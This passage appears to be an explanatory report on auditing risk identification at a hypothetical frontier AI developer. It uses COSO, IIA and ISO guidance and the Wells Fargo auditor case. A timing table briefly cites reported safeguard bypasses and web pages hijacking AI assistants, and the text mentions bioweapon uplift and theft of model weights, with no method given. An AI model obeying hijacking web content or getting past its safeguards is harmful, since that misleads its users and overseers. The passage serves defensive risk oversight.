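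The remedy is to turn "safe for everyone" into objectives specific enough that a failure to meet them would be clear. For example, Meridale might decide not to release any model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. Staff can then ask how Meridale might miss this objective. The tests might be too weak to detect such help, an employee might leak the model before testing ends, or customers might find a way around the safeguards. Without such an objective, Meridale may end up with a single risk entry called "AI safety" that nobody is responsible for.

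Suppose Meridale's mission is to build the world's most capable models and does not mention safety. The auditor could still look for risks of public harm that would break the law, damage the company's reputation or conflict with its stated values, since Principle 4 concerns commitment to those values. A published safety framework would also help, because a company that has promised to prevent certain harms would struggle to deny that this is one of its aims. But if the company has made no such commitment and managers can show that a danger would not affect their objectives, leaving the danger off the risk register is consistent with Principle 10.

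Anderson and Frigo write that the wrong mission will itself create risks, but COSO leaves the choice of mission to the company and so gives an auditor no standard for calling one wrong. The auditor can usefully tell the board that its objectives ignore the public and advise it to change them, but cannot find on that basis that the company has failed to follow COSO's framework. Such a finding is possible only if the board has first adopted an objective that takes the public into account.

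### Criticisms of the framework

Critics are largely right that COSO's principles are too general to test. COSO replies that enterprise risk management is "not a checklist" and that each organization should adapt the principles to its size and business. Its *Compendium of Examples* covers nine invented organizations, from a local financial company to an international charity, but COSO says these are not instructions or best practice. This flexibility lets managers design a process that fits their company, but it also gives auditors more work and managers more room to argue about the audit result.

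Norman Marks (2026) makes a different complaint in *New COSO ERM guidance*, that too much guidance on risk is about managing a list of risks instead of the business, although people take risks when they make decisions. COSO had already said in 2017 that enterprise risk management was more than a list, and its 2026 paper comes much closer to his view. Luttenton and colleagues complain that risk registers and heat maps (colored charts that rank risks by likelihood and impact) often take a lot of effort and change nothing. They would judge a document by whether it improves a decision, speeds up the work or makes clear what the company will do differently when conditions change.

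This is good advice for most business risks. It could do harm at an AI developer if managers applied it too strictly, because a danger that nobody yet understands may not affect any decision this quarter. Managers who dropped it from the register would also lose the record that somebody had raised it. Auditors need some documents that managers find tedious, such as old versions of the register, to tell what the company knew at a given time.

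COSO's emphasis on objectives also has a practical benefit. A company can't search for every possible event, and objectives help people decide where to look. If Meridale wants no more than four hours of downtime a quarter, engineers can work backward to whatever might cause more. But people tend to look for threats to the objectives they already have, and the most surprising dangers may threaten something nobody thought to protect. A company could reduce this problem by occasionally asking staff, without mentioning objectives, who its products might hurt.

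COSO's framework also gives limited help when people are too uncertain to estimate a risk. After identifying risks, a company assesses their severity and ranks them, which is easier when it has some idea of how often they occur. In the 2026 paper, Luttenton and colleagues suggest that leaders write down what must be true for a plan to work, describe a range of outcomes, and agree on triggers that would make them reconsider. Without knowing the probability of an attack, Meridale could agree to postpone a release if outside experts found that the model solved a certain laboratory problem. This is better than inventing a probability, but people can set triggers only for dangers they have thought of, so triggers don't solve the problem of identifying risks.

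### Adoption and effects

Enterprise risk management has spread slowly. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Enhanced Enterprise Risk Management and Strategic Decision-Making* reports that 9% of organizations claimed to have a complete process in 2010 and 34% in 2023. In the AICPA and NC State survey for 2025, the figure was 35% overall and 63% among organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

Many organizations also lack an enterprise-wide risk inventory, the basic document that an auditor would test. Only 43% of those in the 2025 survey kept one, although 75% of the large ones did. When it came to key inventories, 42% said they updated them once a year and 27% said they did not update them at all. An annual update would be slow for a developer that releases a new model every six months.

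The latest edition surveyed 331 senior executives and board members in the second quarter of 2026. AICPA & CIMA's *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (2026) reports that 30% called their organization's risk oversight mature or robust, and 74% had experienced a significant operational surprise within five years. Journal of Accountancy's *Risk response often doesn't match the threat or the opportunity* adds that 43% considered existing risks when evaluating new strategic initiatives, roughly what COSO's Principle 8 calls for. The samples are small and the respondents differ each year, so the drop from 48% in 2025 may be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

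The surprises that executives reported don't prove that companies are bad at finding risks. Executives answered for their own organizations, and "significant" can mean many things. The figures also vary with the survey. *Global State of Enterprise Risk Oversight* (Beasley and Branson, 2024) found that 48% of 623 executives around the world reported such a surprise, counting only those who chose the two strongest answers. An organization that looks hard for problems may also report more of them. These surveys cover enterprise risk management in general, so they can't show whether companies that follow COSO do better than those that follow something else.

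Evidence that enterprise risk management improves results is harder to interpret. LogicManager's *How to Use the COSO 2017 Framework Update* cites a Queen's University study, *The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity*, which found that organizations with mature programs had a market value 25% higher than those that managed risks separately in each department. LogicManager sells risk software, and the person who wrote its article also co-authored the maturity model that supplied the study's data. The higher valuation could also have other causes, since successful companies can afford better risk departments and investors may value good management of every kind.

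Even if mature risk management did raise a company's value by 25%, this would be weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Share prices reflect what investors expect to gain or lose, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares. The study also could not show whether a company's risk register was complete, since a company can be valuable for years while overlooking a danger that has not yet occurred.

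Practitioners themselves seem dissatisfied. In the survey for COSO's 2026 paper, 98% of respondents thought enterprise risk management should play a more strategic role in their organizations. That is unsurprising, since most people would like their own profession to matter more. The 2026 AICPA and NC State result is more telling, because only 11% of executives thought their risk process gave them a unique strategic or competitive advantage.

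### COSO's guidance on AI

COSO published new guidance in 2026 but has not replaced the 2017 framework. RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026) describes three documents: the paper on enterprise risk management, a set of 12 principles for boards, and guidance on generative AI.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) may be less useful to an auditor at Meridale than its title suggests, because it applies COSO's separate internal control framework of 2013, which has 17 principles of its own. Internal controls are checks on operations, reporting and legal compliance, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment. COSO sorts uses of generative AI into eight types of capability and suggests minimum controls and starting measurements for each. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related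 to Generative AI* (2026) lists examples of these capabilities, including extracting data and processing transactions automatically.

This guidance would help Meridale's auditors if the finance department used a model to match invoices with payments. They could check whether someone reviews the model's output and whether the company would notice an error. It would help them much less in assessing whether the same model could teach a customer to make a nerve agent, because it covers how a company controls AI in its own work.

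COSO's earlier paper, *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2021, with Deloitte), applies the enterprise risk management framework and its twenty principles to AI. It is written for organizations that want to adopt AI and expand their use of it, so Meridale's auditors can borrow its general approach but will need criteria for dangerous abilities from elsewhere, starting with the commitments in Meridale's own safety framework.

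## Carrying out an audit of risk identification

The IIA's *Assessing the Risk Management Process*, an optional practice guide from March 2019, gives internal auditors a step-by-step method. It covers all of risk management, so auditors assessing only risk identification have to adapt it.

The IIA's *Assessing the Risk Management Process, 2nd Edition* (2024) updated the advice to match the new standards. It still covers risk appetite, culture, governance and maturity (how developed a company's risk management is). A bigger change is that auditors now work under Standard 9.4 instead of Standard 2120, which the 2019 edition was written to help them meet. Standard 9.4 requires the audit plan to include services that help evaluate and improve risk management. An audit of risk identification can be one of those services, and a board can also ask for it directly.

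Suppose Meridale's board asks for an audit of risk identification. In May, the chief audit executive gives two auditors eight weeks to find out whether the company identifies its significant risks.

### Purpose

The auditors first agree with the board and senior managers on the purpose of the engagement, which could be to give assurance or only advice. The IIA suggests that advice may suit companies with undeveloped risk management, where managers may first need to see why the work is worth doing. But an advisory engagement doesn't give the board a conclusion. Meridale has a risk policy, a risk department and a register with 60 entries, so the auditors have plenty to test and choose assurance.

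Auditors can gather the evidence in one dedicated engagement or over several ordinary audits. Using ordinary audits takes less work, because auditors who are already examining purchasing, for instance, can ask how its staff report risks. But it works badly for risks that arise between departments, since each audit team may assume that another will cover them. Meridale's auditors choose a dedicated engagement and keep it manageable by leaving out how managers rate risks and respond to them.

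The auditors also need to choose which question the audit will answer. In the IIA's guide, the usual aim is to tell the board how mature the company's risk management is and whether that meets expectations. A maturity rating makes it easy to compare this year with last year. Meridale's auditors prefer to ask whether the register omits any significant risk and, if so, why, because they are more likely to find something dangerous that way.

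### Gathering information

The IIA's reading list for this step includes strategy documents, board and committee minutes, business cases for large projects and management's own risk assessments. The IIA points out that people often write down risks without calling them risks. For example, a business case might mention reasons why a project could earn less than planned.

RISK-ACADEMY's *Is IIA secretly trying to kill risk management?*, a mostly hostile review on a blog that advertises risk courses, calls this part of the guide "quite good". It also notes that finance teams compare scenarios and engineers run simulations regardless of the company's risk policy. At Meridale, the equivalent material is in test reports on the models and design notes for the next release.

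Auditors can collect people's views from the top down, from the bottom up, or both:

- In a top-down approach, auditors interview directors and senior managers and read the papers they use. This is quick and brings out risks to the strategy. But it yields little detail, and leaders may have a rosier view of the company's culture than everyone else.
- In a bottom-up approach, auditors interview or survey line managers and supervisors and follow pieces of work from start to finish. They get closer to what people actually do. However, people who use risk terms differently may misread a survey, and some groups will answer more than others. Many will be too busy to take part, which the IIA says may itself show how little priority risk management has.
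- In a combined approach, auditors usually interview senior people and survey junior ones. This gives the fullest picture, although any of the other problems can still occur.

Meridale's auditors combine the two and also interview some junior staff, including engineers, model testers and salespeople. Interviewers can follow up a surprising answer, which a survey doesn't allow, and a junior tester may know more than any director about what a model can do. The auditors ask people what could go wrong in their work and who might get hurt, and mention the register only at the end.

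Auditors also benefit from brainstorming in groups. *From Compliance to Strategic Partnerships* (Nkansa, Barr-Pulliam and Walker, 2025) describes a 2011 experiment in which internal auditors who did this identified more good-quality fraud risks. Auditors are familiar with fraud, so the benefit may be smaller when nobody in the group understands the technology.

### Preliminary risk assessment

Before testing, auditors assess what could go wrong with the activity they are examining. In this engagement, that activity is risk identification, so they list reasons why Meridale might fail to notice or record a risk.

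The IIA's examples of such problems include staff not reporting bad news to their superiors, staff not understanding the language of risk management, and the company paying too little attention to emerging risks. The IIA suggests rating each problem for impact and likelihood and plotting the results on a heat map. RISK-ACADEMY's reviewer objects that there are much better ways to rank risks. A heat map does little harm here, because the auditors are only deciding where to spend their time. But they can learn more by writing down how each problem would produce a gap in the register and what evidence it would leave.

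For example, the auditors at Meridale suspect that the risk department hears only from people who run the current service. If so, the register should be weakest on new contracts and future products, so they read contracts and product plans especially closely.

The IIA also allows auditors to use management's risk assessment at this stage, instead of creating their own, if the company's process is mature. This saves time in an ordinary audit, but it is a poor choice here because the auditors are supposed to judge the quality of management's assessment.

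### Criteria and scope

If the board and senior managers have adequate criteria, the IIA tells auditors to use them. Otherwise, the auditors develop criteria with management, the board or both. Meridale's auditors already have the five COSO-based statements that they agreed with management.

The auditors need to agree on two more things to test whether the register is complete. First, they agree that a significant risk is one that could make Meridale miss any of its nine objectives, or could kill or seriously injure people outside the company. Without the clause on death and injury, managers could later dismiss a danger to the public as irrelevant to the register.

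They then define what counts as a match. A risk on the auditors' list matches a register entry if both describe the same event. It also matches a broader entry, but only if that entry's owner has considered the specific risk. Otherwise a single entry called "AI safety" would match almost everything on the list. Managers and auditors also agree that any unrecorded risk to life will count as a finding, however complete the register is overall.

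The scope covers all nine objectives and the register as it stood in April, before the audit was announced. Managers who know that auditors are coming may tidy the register, and the auditors want to test it in its usual state. Covering only the most important objectives or the highest-rated risks would save time, but the auditors could then overlook risks missing from the register. The rating of a missing risk is unknown, and people may have missed it because they couldn't connect it to any important objective.

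*Internal Audit and Risk Oversight*, from the NC State ERM Initiative, summarizes older IIA advice to audit some lower-rated risks occasionally, in case they have changed. The same reasoning applies to areas that everyone at Meridale considers safe.

The chief audit executive must also decide whether two auditors are enough and whether they know enough about AI models to recognize a danger when they read about one. Meridale borrows a model tester from another company for three weeks.

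### The work program and the gap analysis

The work program is the written plan of tests. The sample tests in the IIA's guide include checking that risk policies are current, finding out where and how often people assess risks, and examining whether anyone has suffered retaliation for reporting a risk. These tests are useful, especially the last, but none of them would show that the organization has missed a particular risk.

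For that, auditors need a gap analysis, using their own independent list of risks. The IIA's guide supports the idea elsewhere, where it says auditors may compare their own risk assessments with management's to judge whether management's are accurate and complete. Meridale's auditors do this in six steps:

1. One auditor and the borrowed tester list Meridale's risks from strategy papers, minutes, product plans, contracts and interviews. They do not look at the register.
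2. For each risk, they write down the possible event, the objective or people it would affect, and where they found it.
3. The other auditor saves a copy of the April register and collects earlier versions and records of rejected suggestions.
4. They compare the two lists using the definitions they agreed with management.
5. If a risk has no match, they search the older records and ask the person most likely to own it.
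6. They show the remaining gaps to managers, who can produce evidence that the auditors missed.

Keeping the first auditor away from the register matters because people who have just read 60 risks tend to think of the same ones. It is inconvenient, and may be impossible in a small audit team where everyone has already read the register. An auditor who has read it can at least finish and date their own list of risks before opening it again.

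The independent list has 48 risks.

| Result | Risks | Example | What the auditors do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a register entry | 36 | The data center loses power | Check that the entry has an owner |
| Falls within a broader entry | 5 | A supplier's update locks customers out, under "supplier failure" | Confirm that the owner has considered it |
| Managers considered and rejected it | 4 | An earthquake damages the data center | Read the reasons |
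| No trace | 3 | The model ranks an urgent hospital call too low | Find out why |

Managers noticed the four rejected risks and recorded a decision, so these are not gaps in identification, though the decisions could still be wrong. In its 2017 guide to Standard 2120, the IIA told auditors to consider whether accepting a risk fits the company's risk appetite. If the chief audit executive thinks managers have accepted too much risk, the executive has to discuss it with senior managers and may need to tell the board. Meridale's reasons are sound. The earthquake entry, for instance, cites a geological survey.

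Managers dispute one of the three gaps, arguing that the entry for service outages covers the hospital risk. It is still a gap under the agreed definition, because a model can rank a call wrongly while the service is running normally, and the owner of the outage entry had never heard of the hospital contract.

The second gap concerns the fall release, which, according to the product plan, will let the model order laboratory supplies for customers. Someone could use this feature to obtain materials for a biological weapon without any person reviewing the order. The register includes the risk that users get instructions for making a pathogen, but not the risk that they obtain the materials.

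The third appears in the board's minutes. To reduce outages, the board approved a second data center, run by another firm, which will hold a copy of the model's weights. Staff there could steal them. The register covers theft by outside hackers and by Meridale's own employees, but not this new route, which Meridale created by trying to reduce a different risk.

The register missed these three risks because nobody had described the contract, the product plan or the second data center as a danger, so managers had no warning to record or reject. The auditors could trace all 15 of the other dangers because somebody had already raised them in engineers' messages and incident reviews.

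### Writing the finding

The auditors write a single finding about the process, which makes the shared cause of the three missing risks harder to ignore. A separate finding for each risk would get it an owner quickly, but managers might add three lines to the register and consider the matter closed. The auditors set out their finding in the usual four parts.

| Part | What the auditors write |
|---|---|
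| Criteria | Meridale's risk policy requires the register to include every significant risk, or a recorded reason for leaving it out. |
| Condition | Three of 48 significant risks that we identified were neither on the April register nor in any record of rejected risks. They concern the hospital contract, orders for laboratory supplies and the second data center. |
| Cause | Each quarter the risk department asks technical teams about their current work. It does not ask the sales team. Nobody reviews new contracts, product plans or board decisions for risks. |
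| Effect | The three risks have no owner and no planned response. Two could lead to deaths outside the company. The hospital service has been running since March, and engineers will finish designing the fall release in six weeks. |

The cause is the hardest part to establish. A manager could have deleted the risks, or a salesperson could have reported one and received no answer. The auditors check the register's editing history and find no deletions. They then interview the people who knew about each project, who all say nobody asked them about risks. This is good evidence for the stated cause, although people who failed to report a risk might say the same thing to avoid blame.

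To fix the problem, managers at Meridale suggest adding the sales team to the quarterly email. This would help with future contracts but not with product plans or board decisions, and a contract signed just after an email would wait almost three months for review. The auditors recommend requiring a short note on risks before anyone approves a major contract, product or site. Managers object that this will slow down sales. The two groups agree to limit the note to one page and to list the types of contract that don't need a note.

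### What the result does not prove

Of the 48 risks on the auditors' own list, 45 were on Meridale's register or had a recorded reason for rejection. This doesn't mean the audit found the register 94% complete, as Meridale's managers would like to say, because nobody knows how many risks are missing from both the list and the register.

The register also shows roughly how much the auditors missed. Their 41 matched risks, including the five within broader entries, correspond to 41 of the register's 60 entries, so the other 19 were not on their list. Even if a few of these are outdated, the auditors clearly overlooked many risks that managers knew about.

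These counts give a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. The auditors found 41 of the 60 registered risks, or about 68%. If they were equally good at finding unregistered risks, the three they found would imply a total of about 4.4 (3 / 0.68), leaving one or two undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because auditors and managers work in the same company and read many of the same documents, so a risk that one group misses is more likely than average to escape the other. The estimate can't account for dangers that nobody has imagined.

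The result also doesn't show whether managers rated the 41 risks correctly, because the auditors didn't test the ratings. A register could contain every risk on the auditors' list and still rank a deadly one near the bottom.

### Reporting to the board

The auditors tell managers about the three risks before issuing the final report. The IIA says internal auditors should alert management to new risks, and there is little reason to delay when hospitals are already using the service. The auditors record the date and keep the finding even if managers fix the register the next day, because the register was incomplete when the auditors tested it.

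Under the rules that applied to the 2019 guide, the final report had to include the engagement's objectives, scope and results, along with any applicable conclusions, recommendations or action plans. Reports should describe scope in more detail than they usually do. Meridale's directors, for example, need to know that the auditors spoke to only some of the staff, did not test the ratings and relied on a borrowed specialist for three weeks.

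The auditors also have to decide how strongly to word their conclusion. They write that Meridale's process captures risks in its current operations well but does not reliably capture risks from new contracts, products and sites. They could easily defend calling the process "generally effective", because the register included most of the risks they looked for, but a director who read only that phrase would not learn that two of the three missing risks could kill people.

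The IIA warns that managers who see risk management as bureaucracy may reject large-scale recommendations, and suggests working on the company's attitude to risk first. This is sensible advice when auditors are recommending a new reporting system, but it would be a bad reason to delay telling the board about a danger to patients.

### Maturity models

The IIA suggests starting an assessment by comparing the company with a maturity model, which describes risk management in stages from primitive to advanced. The IIA's example has five stages, and the table gives shortened descriptions of them.

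| Stage | How the company treats risk | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Staff leave it to the internal auditors | The chief audit executive and the chair of the audit committee |
| 2. Repeatable | People consider it when the need arises | Business managers |
| 3. Defined | Internal audit and control departments share information | Senior executives and directors |
| 4. Managed | It is part of strategic planning, and the company states its risk appetite | All levels of management and the board |
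| 5. Optimized | It is part of all decisions, goals and pay | Everyone |

A company can be at different stages in different respects, and the IIA says that a solid stage 2 or 3 may be good enough. Auditors can use the model to explain to a board what better risk management would look like and to avoid recommending more than the company can handle.

However, the stages describe how people share and use information about risks, and a company can do both well with an incomplete list of risks. Meridale discusses risk when it plans its strategy, has a stated risk appetite and uses the same terms throughout the company, so it could plausibly claim stage 4 despite all three gaps in its register. Even at stage 5, everyone might take part and still miss the same danger.

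Maturity is somewhat related to completeness. If Meridale had really involved everyone, someone would have asked the sales team about the hospitals. Auditors therefore have reason to expect gaps when the maturity score is low, but a high score doesn't rule them out.

The IIA's more detailed descriptions are also inconsistent. Senior managers and the board have documented the company's risk appetite at stage 2, but have only "vaguely defined" it at stage 3, which is supposed to be more advanced. Auditors will need to edit the model before using it.

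Norman Marks criticizes the guide more fundamentally in a post on the First Reference blog. He argues that the IIA looks only at potential harm and ignores whether risk management helps a company achieve its objectives. As an example, he says that UK banks in 2008 cut their risk to the very low level they wanted by stopping lending, and that auditors following the guide would have rated them highly even though they had almost no revenue. Marks would rather ask executives whether risk management helps them make decisions and succeed. He sees "some but little value" in checking whether a register is complete.

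Marks is right that auditors can praise a process that is ruining the business, but he overstates his case against the guide. The IIA refers to opportunities several times and lists missed opportunities among the risks companies need to understand. Marks also praises the guide's advice to consider risks to the risk management process, which led Meridale's auditors to look at contracts and product plans.

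Marks's alternative would also work poorly for catastrophic risk. Meridale's executives might honestly say that risk management helps them choose products and meet revenue targets, even though none of them has thought about orders for laboratory supplies. Most of the people who would suffer from that omission are outsiders, and nobody would ask them. Checking the register is therefore more useful here than Marks allows.

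RISK-ACADEMY's reviewer is harsher and considers stages 2 and 3 equivalent to having no risk management, because risk information does not yet affect important decisions. This goes too far, because a company at stage 2 might hold a workshop only before large projects, but that workshop could still reveal a danger in time to stop the project.

### How these audits fail

The easiest mistake is to copy management's list of risks. An auditor under time pressure may start with the risk register, ask managers whether it looks right and add one or two items from the news. The resulting list will match the register almost perfectly because it isn't independent. An unusually high rate of matches should make the chief audit executive suspicious, and he or she can ask where each item came from. If most came from interviews with the risk department, the auditors have done very little to test management's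 risk identification.

Auditors can also spend the whole engagement checking that forms are complete, for example that every risk has an owner and every review has a date. These checks are worth doing, but they can't reveal a missing risk. They appeal to auditors because they give the same result whoever does them, unlike drawing up an independent list of risks.

Even auditors who know about a serious risk may fail to test it properly or tell the board. One example comes from the American bank Wells Fargo, where thousands of employees under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without customers' permission, charged them for services they hadn't requested or otherwise misled them. In 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought charges against the chief auditor, David Julian, and Paul McLinko, who oversaw audits of the retail bank.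 The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) found that both had acted recklessly.

Wells Fargo had identified the risk, so it would have counted as a match in a gap analysis. From January 2014 through 2016, a management risk committee consistently ranked sales conduct among the bank's five highest risks, except in one February 2015 report that ranked it eighth. Julian was a nonvoting member of that committee.

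The OCC considered one audit in 2013 adequate, but found that the auditors did not properly examine sales misconduct in the branches for the next three years. In 2014 they audited telephone and online sales, although they knew that the problem was in the branches. They planned to cover it in a 2015 audit of how branches opened accounts, but removed sales practices from the scope that October. Julian testified that he learned of this only in March 2016. In the meantime, he repeatedly told the board's audit committee that sales practices would be a focus of the audit.

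The auditors converted another planned audit into "business monitoring", in which they followed reports about the business without testing its controls. McLinko testified that this "couldn't determine the effectiveness" of the controls. Julian argued that monitoring was appropriate while the bank was changing its controls. The OCC replied that companies change their controls all the time, so auditors who waited for the changes to finish might never test anything. Frontier AI developers also change quickly, and their auditors will probably hear the same argument for monitoring instead of testing.

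According to the OCC, Julian's reports falsely reassured the board. He told directors that controls were generally effective but did not tell them that nobody was testing for the misconduct. In October 2015 his own department concluded that the management of sales risk needed improvement, but he did not pass this on. He argued that the board already knew about the problem and that repeating it would bury more useful information. The OCC rejected this argument because the misconduct was continuing and the board needed an independent view of it. It would have helped to follow the older IIA advice, summarized by the NC State ERM Initiative, to report separately to the board any high risks that the audit plan left out.

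Both men said the OCC should have judged them only by the IIA's standards, which their experts believed they had met. The OCC called those standards a relevant baseline but relied mainly on its own rules and handbook for bank auditors. The dispute suggests that auditors can disagree widely about what the IIA's standards require, even when a company knows about a risk and has ranked it highly.

In January 2025 the OCC ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million, and both appealed to a federal court. In April 2025 the OCC announced settlements of $100,000 with Julian and $50,000 with McLinko (OCC, 2025). Neither admitted wrongdoing (Texas Ally, *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive*). Both accepted personal orders to follow the policies of any bank that employs them in future and to keep their audits independent or objective (Reg Report, *Pair of Wells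 Fargo auditors reaches settlement with regulator over phony sales practices*, 2025). In October 2025 the OCC settled its last case against a former Wells Fargo executive without requiring a payment (American Banker, *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*).

No court ruled on the OCC's findings about the auditors. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian says he did his job fully and accuses the OCC of using him to distract from its own poor supervision. He has some support from within the OCC, which admitted in 2017 that it had acted too slowly. One of its examiners also wrote in May 2015 that management was the problem and that blaming the auditors would target the wrong people. The OCC maintains that its case was fully justified.

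The small settlement leaves open who was to blame, but it does not change the evidence about what the auditors tested. In September 2016 Julian wrote to a colleague that he would like to say they had tested for such activity in the retail bank, but "I don't think we did." Meridale's board could guard against a similar failure by requiring the chief audit executive to report any reduction in the scope of an audit the board requested.

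### Research on internal audit's contribution

Some research suggests that good internal auditors help companies manage risk, but there is little evidence on whether they help companies find risks they have missed. Nkansa and colleagues reviewed 77 studies published in 23 journals between 2004 and 2024. Studies in the review found that companies with better internal audit functions had less misconduct by managers and fewer weaknesses in their tax controls. Another study found that internal auditors who used technology-based techniques identified more significant risk factors.

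Most of this evidence is indirect. Researchers have limited access to data on what internal auditors do, so only six of the 77 studies used existing records. Most of the others were experiments, surveys or a mixture of methods. The results may also reflect the kind of company studied. One survey found that companies with mature risk management tend to have mature internal audit functions, but either could encourage the other, or a demanding board could cause both.

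Another limitation is the outcomes the studies examined. Of the 77 studies, 34 concern assurance work, and many of those deal with financial reporting, fraud or whether external auditors rely on internal ones. None of the main findings that Nkansa and colleagues list for these 34 is about how complete a company's risk register was. A better test would compare similar companies with and without an independent gap analysis, and count how many later incidents involved risks missing from their registers.

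A 2018 survey about information security may be the closest evidence for an AI developer. In it, companies whose internal auditors and security staff had a better relationship detected more security incidents, both before and after the incidents caused serious harm. Security staff, like the people who test AI models, understand technical dangers that auditors may not recognize, and they may tell auditors more if they trust them. But closeness can make auditors reluctant to criticize, and the OCC's findings against McLinko included a failure to stay independent of the retail bank he audited. Meridale's auditors can reduce that danger by asking the model testers to help with the list of risks but deciding themselves what counts as a gap.

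## Testing how new and emerging risks are found

Meridale's gap analysis showed what the register lacked in April, but it gave little indication of how soon the company would notice a danger that first appeared in June. To judge that, auditors need to test how the company monitors for changes and how quickly it acts on what it finds.

### What the IIA, COSO and ISO advise

The IIA's guidance on Standard 9.4 recommends that the chief audit executive develop a process to identify and assess "significant, new, and emerging risks" that the audit plan might need to cover. The only fixed interval in the standard is the yearly risk assessment, but the IIA adds that in a fast-changing organization, the chief audit executive may need to update the plan every six months, quarterly or even monthly. If a new risk can't wait for a scheduled discussion with the board, the chief audit executive should tell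 the board about the changed plan immediately and get formal approval as soon as possible.

Most of this is advice, but the chief audit executive must update the audit plan in a "timely" way when risks change. The IIA doesn't set a number of days. An audit function that looked for new risks only once a year could still conform if it revised the plan promptly whenever it heard of a change.

The IIA intends this process to help auditors choose what to audit and does not offer it as a benchmark for managers. It is still useful when auditing risk identification, because auditors who follow outside developments will have a list of events that managers should also have noticed.

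The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan*, an optional guide whose second edition came out in July 2025, lists what auditors can follow to spot emerging risks: competitors, new laws, geopolitics, whistleblower reports, new projects, and risks that regulators, consultants or industry groups have pointed out. The list leaves out scientific research. This matters little for most companies, but at a frontier AI developer the first sign of a new danger may well be a paper about what a model can do. Like COSO's principles, the IIA's suggested questions start from the organization's objectives, so they may miss harm to outsiders.

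COSO deals with new risks mainly through Principle 15, under which a company identifies and assesses changes that may substantially affect its strategy and business objectives. These changes can be internal, such as rapid growth or new leadership, or external, such as new regulation. Auditors can test this by picking a large change and asking what managers did about its risks. The word "substantially" is a weak point because managers may take it to refer to the size of the change. Meridale's contract with the hospital group might bring in 1% of its revenue, so a manager who judged changes by their size would have ignored it.

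The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, gives more detailed advice in *Guidelines for managing an emerging risk to enhance resilience* (ISO/TS 31050, 2023). Emerging risks there include those entirely new to the organization and familiar risks in a setting where existing knowledge no longer applies, like Meridale's outages once hospitals depended on the service. They also include new combinations of known risks, for example when a model that might explain how to make a pathogen gains the ability to order laboratory supplies.

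ISO recommends continually scanning for changes in an organization's circumstances. The insurance broker WTW, in *ISO 31050 introducing the risk intelligence cycle for emerging risks* (2024), describes ISO's method as two connected cycles, one external and one internal. In the external cycle, the organization looks for changes that could be early warnings of a threat or an opportunity.

ISO acknowledges that early signals are open to interpretation and bias, and that some risks emerge with little warning. In many cases, an organization initially can't describe a scenario, estimate its likelihood, foresee the consequences or identify controls.

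### Testing the process

In September, Meridale's auditors return to test how the company notices new risks. They first ask who is responsible for looking. Meridale's policy gives the job to "all staff", but in practice one risk analyst does it by reading industry newsletters on Fridays. The company's researchers read new papers every day, and nobody has asked them to pass on anything worrying. The auditors go through the analyst's notes for the past quarter, compare her sources with the places where recent dangers first came to light, and find that none of her newsletters covers biology.

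A company also needs to define events that trigger a risk review between the scheduled ones. Meridale's policy calls for a review whenever "the risk profile changes materially". This is circular, since someone has to review the risks to know that the profile has changed. Better triggers are events that anyone can recognize, such as a first customer in health care or a model gaining access to a new tool. Auditors can then list each time one of these events happened and check whether a review followed.

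Only department heads can add a risk to Meridale's register, so a model tester who notices a danger has to persuade a manager whose product the entry might delay. The auditors trace the 20 newest entries and find that only one was first raised by someone below that level. Letting anyone add a provisional entry would remove this obstacle, but the risk staff would have to sort through more duplicates and false alarms.

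The auditors then look for risks that people considered too uncertain to rate. Meridale's register software will not save an entry without scores for likelihood and impact, so staff have to invent scores or leave the risk out. The auditors find four such risks in the analyst's private spreadsheet. A separate list of unrated risks would solve this, if each entry had an owner, a date for the next review and a note of what evidence would help. ISO suggests that people can meanwhile learn from similar, better-understood risks. But managers may also use the list to shelve inconvenient risks, so auditors should check how long each entry has been there and what anyone has done about it.

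Meridale already records which suggested risks it rejects and why, but the auditors also want to know whether anyone reviews them later. In July, managers rejected one risk because the current model can't plan laboratory work. That was a good reason at the time, but the next model may be able to do this. Whoever rejects a risk for a reason like this should also record what would justify reconsidering the risk.

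### Timing six outside signals

Auditors can measure how fast the process works by following real events through it. Meridale's auditors choose six outside signals from the past year that could bear on serious harm. They draw these from their own reading, because the company's records include only the signals that somebody noticed. For each signal, they measure the time from the day it became public until someone at Meridale added the risk to the register or rejected it with a reason.

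Meridale releases an update or a new model every 60 days. Managers agreed before the test that the company should assess a serious signal before the next release.

| Signal | Days until the next release | Days until Meridale assessed it | Releases in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival reports that users got past its safeguards | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| A regulator warns about automated scam calls | 50 | 20 | 0 |
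| Security researchers show that a web page can hijack an AI assistant | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| A legislature passes a law on AI in hospitals | 55 | 40 | 0 |
| Published research shows that models can correct failed laboratory work | 50 | 70 | 1 |
| Published research shows a way to get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks | 20 | 135 | 2 |

Two of the six assessments came too late for the next release, and the slower one, which took 135 days, also came too late for the release after that. Managers say the process keeps up with releases because the median time was 32.5 days (halfway between 25 and 40) and the mean was 50, both under 60. But assessing one signal in ten days does not make up for taking 135 days over another.

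The other four assessments were on time partly by luck. The hospital law passed 55 days before a release, so Meridale's 40-day assessment finished in time. If the law had passed 30 days before, the assessment would have been late. When signals arrive at random, an assessment that takes 40 days has a 40 in 60 chance of missing the next release, and one that takes more than 60 days always misses it. For Meridale's six signals, the chances are 17%, 33%, 42%, 67%, 100% and 100%. These add up to an expected 3.6 late assessments, so at this speed Meridale should expect to assess more than half of such signals too late for the next release.

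The two assessments were late for different reasons. The analyst saw the laboratory research within five days, but waited 65 days for a biologist to read it. Nobody at Meridale noticed the DNA research for 110 days, and the assessment took another 25. A biologist on call would fix the first delay, and a wider range of sources would fix the second. In both cases Meridale was slow because the subject was unfamiliar, which is when it most needs the process to work.

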